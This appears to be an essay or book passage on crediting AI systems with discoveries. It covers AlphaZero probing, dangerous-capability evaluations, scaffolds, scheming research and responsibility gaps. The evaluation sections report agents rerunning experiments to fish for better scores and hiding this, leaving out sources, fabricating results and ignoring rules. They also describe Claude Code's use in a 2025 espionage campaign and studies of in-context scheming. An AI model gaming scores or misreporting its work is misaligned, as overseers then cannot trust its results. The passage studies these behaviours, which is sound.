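A strong move could come from a general grasp of the game or from many unrelated habits. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for familiar chess concepts inside the network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

Researchers took positions from human games and used existing software to label each one, for example with a score for king safety or whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum that estimates the label from a small selection of these numbers, and tested it on new positions. As a control, they fitted probes to the raw description of the board. If a probe works much better on a later layer than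 on the raw board, the network has probably computed something close to the labeled concept.

Many probes worked well. One placed halfway through the network accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall assessment of a position. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess textbooks. Concepts such as king safety and mobility became important later in training than the count of pieces.

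Before he had seen the probe results, Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training. He noticed much the same order of learning as in those results. An early version misjudged the value of pieces, and later ones improved at judging attacks on the king.

The network also contained information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting this requires looking one move ahead, so the network had learned at least some look-ahead. The learned component and the search procedure are therefore less separate than one might infer from the ratings.

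Probes have limits, which McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The probe may also be detecting a different feature that often occurs with the concept. Several concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. Strong play can hide serious gaps, as attacks on Go programs have shown.

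No person gave AlphaZero these concepts, so by Boden's distinction they were new to the system but not to history. Similar concepts developed in a second training run, which suggests that the game and the system's design together lead a learner towards them. AlphaZero's choice of openings, however, developed differently from that of human players. The earliest recorded players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other openings became popular over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible first moves as equally likely and gradually narrowed its choice.

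### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already know how to label. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have.

They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations, a list of weights **v**, such that

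**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ is the list of activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ the list along a rejected one. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used as few activations as possible. The idea is that the search preferred one line because it contained more of some concept, and that the direction measures this concept. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

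Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining direction better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of those left.

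The final filter measures novelty only roughly. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so it may represent positions like those in more detail whether or not people understand the ideas in them. A concept can also be familiar to players but rare in their games.

The best evidence comes from four leading grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. They first chose moves without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

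| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. If teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The smallest improvement was one puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The grandmasters may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to give up pieces for activity, rather than the particular concepts.

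One puzzle shows what a new idea might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into a pawn advance that weakened the protection of Black's king, and then brought the bishop back to the natural square. In one line AlphaZero calculated, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses with a bishop, and Schut and colleagues think the possible novelty lies in the planned sacrifice, which would make AlphaZero's play a new combination of known ideas.

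This evidence bears on attributability more directly than a single brilliant move does. Whatever the directions represent, they apply to many positions, and an earlier network could learn from examples of them, so they look like lasting tendencies of the trained system. However, they do not belong to the network alone, because Schut and colleagues used the search to choose which lines to compare.

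### Four training runs and two openings

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times with the same design but different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the network's initial numbers. They compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a knight. Black has two main replies. The older one, 3...a6, challenges the bishop with a pawn. The other, 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin Defence, brings out a second knight.

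| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Both together | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The percentages are the network's probabilities before any search. The network strongly favored one reply in two runs and the other reply in the other two. The designers supplied the same rules, objective, search procedure and network structure each time, so these alone cannot have determined the choice, and the designers did not build in a preference for 3...a6.

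The bottom row limits this argument. In every run, the two replies together received about 94% of the probability. The design and the game narrowed the choice to two good moves, and chance seems to have settled which one the network came to prefer. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two, so the choice mattered little. Four runs are also too few to estimate the odds precisely. Two results out of four are consistent, at the 95% level, with a probability of preferring 3...a6 anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

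The comparison also can't show how much the design mattered, because all four runs had the same design and its effects couldn't appear as differences between them. Lewontin made the same point about surveys of similar plants. To measure the design's effect, researchers would have to change it, train each version with many seeds, and compare the results.

A random seed does not make a choice the system's own, just as it does not make a random number generator's output the generator's own. Showing that the designers did not fix a result removes one reason to credit them, but it does not by itself give a reason to credit the system.

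Variation between runs is a poor test of whether a discovery is the system's own, because it would credit the system with its arbitrary preferences but not its best discoveries. If every run found the same move because it was the strongest, the designers would deserve credit for building a method that reliably finds it. But they would not have found the move themselves, just as a teacher does not solve a problem by having pupils who all get it right.

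Even so, a network that gives 3...a6 a probability of 89% has a stable tendency to favour it, whatever produced that tendency.

The same distinction applies to move 37. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* asks whether AlphaGo, exactly as it was before the match, was bound to play the move despite some random choices in its search. Running that version many times from the same position would show whether the move reflected a stable tendency or a lucky search. Training new versions from different random seeds would show how often the designers' method produces a system that finds the move.

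## Judging autonomy in dangerous-capability evaluations

Replaying move 37 would settle a point of Go history. Safety evaluators face the same kind of question about systems that could hurt people, often with a release date approaching. Their dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could do serious harm or help somebody else do it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or by carrying out AI research that people can no longer follow. Evaluators often report the result as a degree of autonomy, but that word can cover three separate matters:

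- **System ability:** what the model can do together with its scaffold.
- **Model contribution:** how much of that ability would disappear with a weaker model, or none, in the same scaffold.
- **Choice of strategy:** whether the model picked its approach, or a prompt, tool or evaluator led it there.

Suppose a scaffold for finding faults in software completes 2 of 10 tasks with last year's model and 7 with this year's. This year's model completes only 1 when given a plain prompt without the scaffold. The system's ability is 7 out of 10, and replacing the old model accounts for 5 of those. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully report that the model alone completes 1. We can't tell from these numbers whether the model or the scaffold's designers chose the strategy. If the scaffold's prompt lists the kinds of fault to look for, the model may have worked through that list.

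The combined ability of the model and its scaffold matters most for judging the danger of a deployed system, because a hospital that loses its records to an attack is harmed just as much if the scaffold did the planning. The model's contribution matters more for forecasts. If the scaffold supplies the hard parts, the danger spreads with that scaffold, perhaps to people using cheap models. If the model supplies them, many other scaffolds will probably work too, and the next model may need less help. To judge a model's tendencies, evaluators need to know whether the model chose the strategy. A model that deceives when nobody has suggested it may do so again on an ordinary task, but deception on instruction is mainly evidence that the model follows instructions.

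### Elicitation and uplift

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, faced this problem while preparing a test of AI agents as researchers. In an early pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could not effectively use OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. That failure doesn't show what the model could do in a scaffold built for it. The team then switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which at first skimmed the literature and wrote unreadable papers. It did much better on both counts after they turned up its reasoning.

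Kirgis and colleagues call the general problem "scaffold overhang", in which a broken tool, a missing instruction or a missing checker hides an ability that the model has. An evaluator who responds by rewriting the prompts after every failure may end up writing the solution into them. To guard against this, Kirgis and colleagues allowed only changes that would suit machine-learning research in general, and none aimed at the particular questions they had set.

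Evaluators should record human prompts even when they only tell the model to continue. PostTrainBench tests how well agents improve small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out. This is fair when measuring the system's ability, since a few lines of code could send the same message. But the score alone doesn't show that the model tends to stop early, which a forecaster would want to know.

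Uplift is how much more a person can do with the system than without it. A model can give a lot of uplift with very little autonomy, for example by doing a skilled person's calculations ten times faster while that person makes every decision. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of

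8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

This is a substitution test in which people are part of the system, and random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers got the better model. The test measures one model's advantage over another. Nobody in the comparison worked without AI, so the total uplift from AI could be much larger than 1.8. The task also had a clear score to improve, which suits current models better than a vague question does.

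### Scaffolds in safety thresholds

AI companies use frontier safety frameworks to specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions define most of their thresholds for AI research by what a system accomplishes, so a model can meet such a threshold even with help from a scaffold.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the first when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost. A model reaches the "high" level in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The test in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who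 works remotely.

The acceleration threshold and OpenAI's "high" level are about uplift, while the other two are about replacing people, so a company could cross one kind of threshold long before the other. Under Google DeepMind's framework, evaluators try to give the model suitable scaffolding so that the results cover systems other people are likely to build with it. Under Anthropic's, testers should allow for the gains that outsiders could get from scaffolding and further training.

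This is the right approach for judging danger, but it leaves two gaps. AI progress can speed up because a company bought more chips, so an acceleration threshold needs an estimate of how much the model contributed. It is also unclear whether "all the work" of a research team includes picking the questions. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026, lists both of the company's AI-research thresholds as not reached. How reassuring this result is depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

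### Rediscovering a training method

Two tests from 2026 were meant to measure the harder part of AI research, finding a promising idea without being given one. In one, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way of training language models that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a strong method, recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

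GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch had to discount these gains, and anyone using such an agent for real research would have to check its work just as closely.

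By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It did not acknowledge the source, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the original paper's score, whether it recalled the method or was given the paper.

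Giving agents the idea tests whether the idea was all they lacked. Agents that had it still didn't match SDPO, so carrying out the idea was also an obstacle, at least within this budget.

The result for Fable 5 is also harder to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied during Epoch's test, the result may be a fair measure of the product customers can use but a poor measure of the underlying model. The limits evidently leave some ability intact, since METR's participants did better with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6 on a task from the same field.

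### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis and colleagues ran the other test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the problem.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each, Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking, a separate computing budget, and access to the open web. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

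The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their co-authors for predictions, and 9 of the 11 who responded on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Only one obstacle, a fault in OpenClaw itself, needed human help.

The papers were still bad. The original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, and nobody had suggested them, so the models deserve credit for that much of the strategy. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them at the first poor result. The agent working on personas had planned around 40 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then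 spent most of the remaining time arguing that no method of the kind it sought could work. One author called this inference "a huge leap".

The scaffold's automatic reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later criticized, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored written rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Building good research practice into a scaffold does not guarantee that the system will follow it, so evaluators have to watch what the agent does instead of relying on a list of the scaffold's rules.

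People intervened three times. They repaired the fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable draft. The extension made sense because Kirgis and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of what the agents could do. But the agents' behavior before the extension shows more about their tendencies. One agent declared its work finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

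To check whether OpenClaw caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it also contributed nothing new and ran experiments that were too small. The repeat changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't separate their effects, but it does make one faulty scaffold an unlikely explanation for the failure.

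The sample was small, with two questions and a handful of runs, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. The team published reviews and logs so that others could disagree.

Developers who use agents every day describe a similar division of labour. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a small language model from two institutes in Zhongguancun, Beijing, includes ratings by nine of the people who built the model with the help of many agents. They rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the architecture or the learning algorithm. These ratings are the builders' own impressions, but they fit what the graders found.

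The agents in the two tests differed in honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be partly because Epoch's agents had to raise a number, while those in the shadow evaluation had to satisfy reviewers. The scaffold also helped. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it had instructions to check their work.

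### Hints and scaffolds

An evaluator can overrate a model by crediting it with an idea that people supplied. GPT-6 Astra's score is a mild case, because the idea came from its training data and Epoch noticed this. The physicist's hint to Claude Code about the blurring of galaxies is a clearer case, because an evaluator who read a log without the hint would have reason to think the agent could find such mistakes on its own.

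The opposite error is to dismiss an ability because the model needed a scaffold. An evaluator who had tried the eigenweight problems on Deep Think but not on Aletheia would have reported that the ability did not exist.

Building a scaffold may also take very little effort. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) presents a free one that turns ordinary coding agents into research assistants. It works with any leading language model, and a researcher can install it within minutes. Much of it consists of ten written instructions, called "commandments", such as changing one variable per experiment and trying a quick check before a full test. For safety purposes, a model has an ability even if that ability appears only after ten minutes of setup.

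Zimmer and colleagues' longest session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention, but people could still have supplied much of the strategy. Like the autonomy levels for mathematics, their scale runs from no AI at all to a nearly independent agent. Even at the top level, a researcher supplies the question and a plan, and may add approaches that have already failed and directions that look promising. The researcher also inspects the reports from time to time and corrects the agent's course. Counting only the hours without intervention would leave out what people wrote before the session began.

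Evaluators can avoid both errors more easily by asking whether the same help would be available in real use. A commandment about changing one variable helps with thousands of problems, and anyone can copy it, so general help of this kind belongs in a measurement of system ability. The physicist's message helped with one problem, and only someone who understood that problem could have sent it. Such specific help belongs in the measurement only if the likely user is an expert, and the evaluator should then state that the result measures uplift for experts.

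### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

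According to the same account, people chose the targets and built a framework around Claude that tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and collected the results. Most of the tools were standard ones for testing network security. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

Outside security researchers, including several quoted by Ars Technica that month, doubted how much was new. Some compared the campaign to hacking toolkits that have automated parts of such work for decades. Others complained that Anthropic had not released the technical details needed to check its account.

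Like other percentage splits, the 80–90% estimate seems to count work done, but a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps, as they did in the galaxy project. A model could carry out a high share of the steps whether it planned the intrusions itself or followed a plan built into the framework.

This dispute matters little to an organisation on the target list, because some intrusions succeeded and the system that carried them out was dangerous whichever part contributed most. The critics' comparison with older toolkits is a claim about how much the model contributed. In principle, evaluators could test it by running the same framework in a closed test network with Claude, with a weaker model and with ordinary scripts, and comparing the results. Anthropic's account includes no such comparison, so neither side has shown how much the model added. The campaign shows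 that Claude could be made to take part in attacks on networks, but it is poor evidence that Claude tends to attack them, since people chose the victims and designed the framework for that purpose.

### Scheming studies and their critics

Whether a model chose its strategy matters most in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the model's developers or users do not share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known subject was Nim, a chimpanzee who learned many signs. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of the sessions, he found that Nim often responded to his teachers' prompts or repeated signs they had just made.

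Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming risk repeating the mistakes of ape-language research. Ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what would count as language. A transcript in which a model lies to its supervisor is also a striking anecdote. To learn whether the model tends to lie, researchers need to know how often it lies, what the prompt encouraged, and what the model does in a comparable situation where lying would gain it nothing.

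*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, offered one answer before the critique appeared. Many of its scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at almost any cost, the kind of prompt critics object to. But it also reported rare cases in which models schemed when given only a goal, with no strong push to pursue it. Those cases are better evidence about tendencies than the rest, though a chance misreading of the prompt is hardest to rule out when cases are rare.

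Evaluators can also reply that an anecdote is sometimes enough. One transcript in which a model deceives its supervisor under heavy prompting proves that the model is capable of deception, and a company deciding on safeguards needs to know that. But the transcript does not show how often the model would deceive anyone without such prompting.

Rerunning a test under changed conditions comes closer to the controls that Summerfield and colleagues want. Suppose a model attacks a target outside the exercise during a test. Evaluators can rerun the scenario many times and tell the model that the target belongs to a real person who has nothing to do with the test. If it attacks just as often, the attacks are less likely to come from a simple misunderstanding about the target, unless the model did not believe the message. Evaluators can also put a newer model in the same scenario. If that model attacks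 less often but writes more often that it is being tested, its better behaviour may not carry over to situations it takes to be real.

### What an evaluation should report

- **Claim:** whether the result is about system ability, the model's contribution or its choice of strategy.
- **Model:** the exact version, its reasoning setting, and any limits the developer has placed on its abilities.
- **Scaffold:** the prompts, tools, memory, automatic reviewers and restarts, with anything specific to the task marked as such.
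- **Human help:** every message or repair during the run, and what the system had already found by then.
- **Prior knowledge:** whether the answer could have been in the training data or within reach of a search.
- **Comparisons:** the score of a weaker model in the same scaffold, and of the same model in a simpler one, on equal budgets.
- **Runs:** how many there were, including pilots and failures, and how much of the budget each one used.
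- **Tendencies:** what the model did without the suggested goal or strategy, how often, and whether it said that it was being tested.

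## Assigning responsibility

An evaluator may find that a model chose its own strategy, but this does not settle who is responsible for the result. Originating an act is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it. When a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay for the bite despite having neither planned nor foreseen it. Someone who repeats a slander can be liable for repeating it even though they did not invent it.

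"Responsibility" covers several things. Blame is moral criticism for a fault. Liability is a legal duty to compensate a victim or pay a penalty, sometimes without fault. Credit is recognition for a good result, and may bring a prize, a patent or a job.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument, with one step spelled out that often goes without saying, runs as follows:

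1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know enough about its behaviour in advance and had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor fully control what it will do, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
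5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and applied the argument to legal liability as well as moral blame. He thought society could close the gap only by giving up such machines, and he considered that unrealistic. Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

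The argument depends on "own" meaning unpredictable. A result can originate in a system and still be easy to foresee, in which case the second premise is false and the makers have no excuse. "Predict" is also ambiguous, because developers can sometimes rule out certain actions without knowing which action a system will take. AlphaGo's developers could not have predicted move 37, but they could be sure that the program would not place a stone on an occupied point, because it considered only legal moves. An agent with a web browser and a company's passwords has far more ways to surprise people. Its developers may not know what it will do, but they know what access they have given it and can revoke that access.

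### Blame for releasing an unpredictable system

Many critics of Matthias look at the earlier decision to release the system. A company that knows it cannot predict a system's behaviour knows something important about the risk before release, and it can test the system further, restrict it or decide not to release it.

A company can even be nearly certain of harm without being able to describe it. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful and unauthorised in one run out of 100,000, each time in a different way, and customers run it 200,000 times. The chance of at least one such incident is

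1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

Nobody could predict the victim or the method, but "we could not have known" would be a poor excuse from anyone who had seen these figures.

Courts have long held people liable for the kind of harm they should have foreseen, even if they could not have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a canvas shelter over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went inside to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because they should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though they could not have been expected to foresee the explosion.

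This reply does not fully close the gap. A developer might test a system thoroughly, limit its access and watch it closely, and the system might still do a kind of harm that no reasonable person had considered, in which case nobody has done anything wrong. One can accept that as a misfortune, as people do when a well-maintained bridge fails in an unprecedented storm. But the philosopher John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who suffer a serious injury usually want somebody to punish, and that robots could leave them with no suitable target. He called this a retribution gap. The danger is that people will fill it by punishing whoever was most closely involved, even if that person was not at fault.

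### Liability without fault

A person can owe compensation without having been at fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through into disused shafts below and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords still made him pay, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. English courts have since limited the rule to foreseeable kinds of damage, though the escape itself need not have been foreseeable.

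Rules like this are a direct answer to Matthias's claim about liability. He is right that it would be unfair to condemn the mill owner as a wrongdoer, but it isn't obviously unfair to make the owner bear the cost, since he chose to build the reservoir and would have kept the profits, whereas his neighbour had no say. A developer that earns money from an unpredictable agent is in much the same position towards a stranger the agent harms.

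### Sharing responsibility or taking it on

Harm from an AI system often involves a developer, a company that builds a product on the model, and a user, and each may have contributed too little to seem at fault alone. In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed holding everyone in such a network responsible for the outcome unless they can show they had no part in it. His proposal is meant to make each of them watch the others, and it applies even if no one intended harm.

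People can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that an officer of high enough rank could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Having a volunteer makes it clear who will have to explain, apologise and put things right. But a promise cannot make someone guilty of an act they had no way to prevent, and an organisation may choose someone with little power to refuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

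The remedy is to match people's duties to their powers, so that anyone who must answer for an agent can see what it is doing, stop it and refuse to release it.

### Less credit for good results, full blame for bad ones

Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm described the reverse of Matthias's problem in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. To achieve something, a person must bring about a valuable outcome through some effort and ability. When a machine takes over the difficult part, the result may be good without being anyone's achievement. Danaher and Nyholm worry that this will make work less meaningful, because achievement is part of what people value in it.

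Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues combined the two problems in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). A person who asks a language model for an essay and gets an excellent one has shown little skill and deserves little credit. If the essay contains an invented quotation and the person publishes it unchecked, they deserve blame as if no model had been involved. The judgements differ because credit usually has to be earned by effort or talent, while carelessness is enough for blame.

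The asymmetry between credit and blame holds best for a user who types one line and passes on the answer. In Knuth's case, Stappers earned real credit for choosing to pose the puzzle, keeping Claude working and testing the rule up to m = 101. The mathematicians who reworked Aletheia's proofs earned more. A developer that knows its model invents quotations but advertises it as reliable deserves some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the user.

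On Danaher and Nyholm's account, the missing credit may disappear. On Clark and Khosrowi's collective view, the machine's contribution also counts, so the discovery still has discoverers even if no person among them achieved very much. The two accounts are compatible because a machine can contribute to a discovery without having a career or a sense of pride that could benefit from the credit.

Some people don't mind losing the human achievement. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that research exists to enlarge public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He compares mathematicians who would keep AI away from certain problems to a coachman who insists that the point of travel is the journey. People could still value human proofs as they value handmade goods. His argument is persuasive about whether to use AI,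 but the achievement gap would remain, because a better supply of theorems does not give a mathematician anything to be proud of.

Credit also has a practical use in hiring. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judging a paper's quality from deciding who deserves credit for it, and notes that universities do both. Science exists to produce knowledge, so a computer's help is no objection to a result, whereas it is cheating in chess because the game exists to test players. But a hiring committee also uses a scientist's past papers to predict future ones, and those papers are weaker evidence about the scientist if the committee cannot separate the scientist's part from the machine's.

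The easiest way to avoid losing credit is not to disclose the use of AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that disclosing AI help lowers readers' rating of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had a policy that required disclosure. These figures do not show how many authors used AI without disclosing it, but they suggest that a missing disclosure is very weak evidence that people did the work.

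### How people assign credit and blame

The way people describe a system affects who gets the credit for what it makes. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a neural network, for $432,500. The French collective Obvious received the money, although it had relied on code that another artist, Robbie Barrat, had shared online. *Who gets credit for AI-generated art?* (Epstein et al., 2020) starts from this case. In a survey, participants who saw an AI system as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility for the art. In an experiment, the researchers described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent description led participants to see the system as more humanlike, and to assign less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologists who developed it.

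The wording changed while the contributions stayed the same, so participants' answers are a poor guide to what each party did. The answers also suggest that when a company announces that its model "discovered" something, it is likely to gain credit at the user's expense, even if the word is accurate.

Brian Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the asymmetry in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text with no AI, with a standard language model, or with a model further trained on that person's earlier writing. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for a helpful text than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text,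 except partly in China. British participants blamed people more for a harmful text produced with either kind of model than for one produced without AI.

This fits the asymmetry between credit and blame well. People received more credit when more of their own work had gone into the output, even though they had done that work earlier, while blame hardly changed. The result comes from judgments of short invented stories, and people may judge differently when they know the user or were harmed themselves.

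In another study from 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed whichever had erred. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less than the person. An investigator who follows public opinion could therefore overlook a design fault when a person also made a mistake.

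### Patents and copyright

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has led courts to consider whether a machine can be credited with an invention. He applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and said that it had made both inventions by itself.

Thaler lost almost everywhere he tried to have his AI system, DABUS, recognized as an inventor. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion under British law in December 2023. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a compromise in 2024, allowing an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that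 he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

The American and British judges took as given Thaler's account that DABUS had devised the inventions itself, and ruled that this left him without an inventor the law could recognise. A finding that an invention was entirely the system's own would therefore count against a patent, which gives applicants a reason to emphasise any human contribution.

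The US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. The old guidance asked whether a person had made a significant contribution, using a test designed for several human inventors working together. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software. If one person worked with an AI system, that person counts as the inventor only if they conceived the invention, which means having a definite and complete idea of it. This rule is easy to apply to a chemist who designs a molecule and has a model calculate its properties. It is much harder to apply to someone who describes a problem and receives a finished design, because that person had no complete idea of the invention until the system supplied it.

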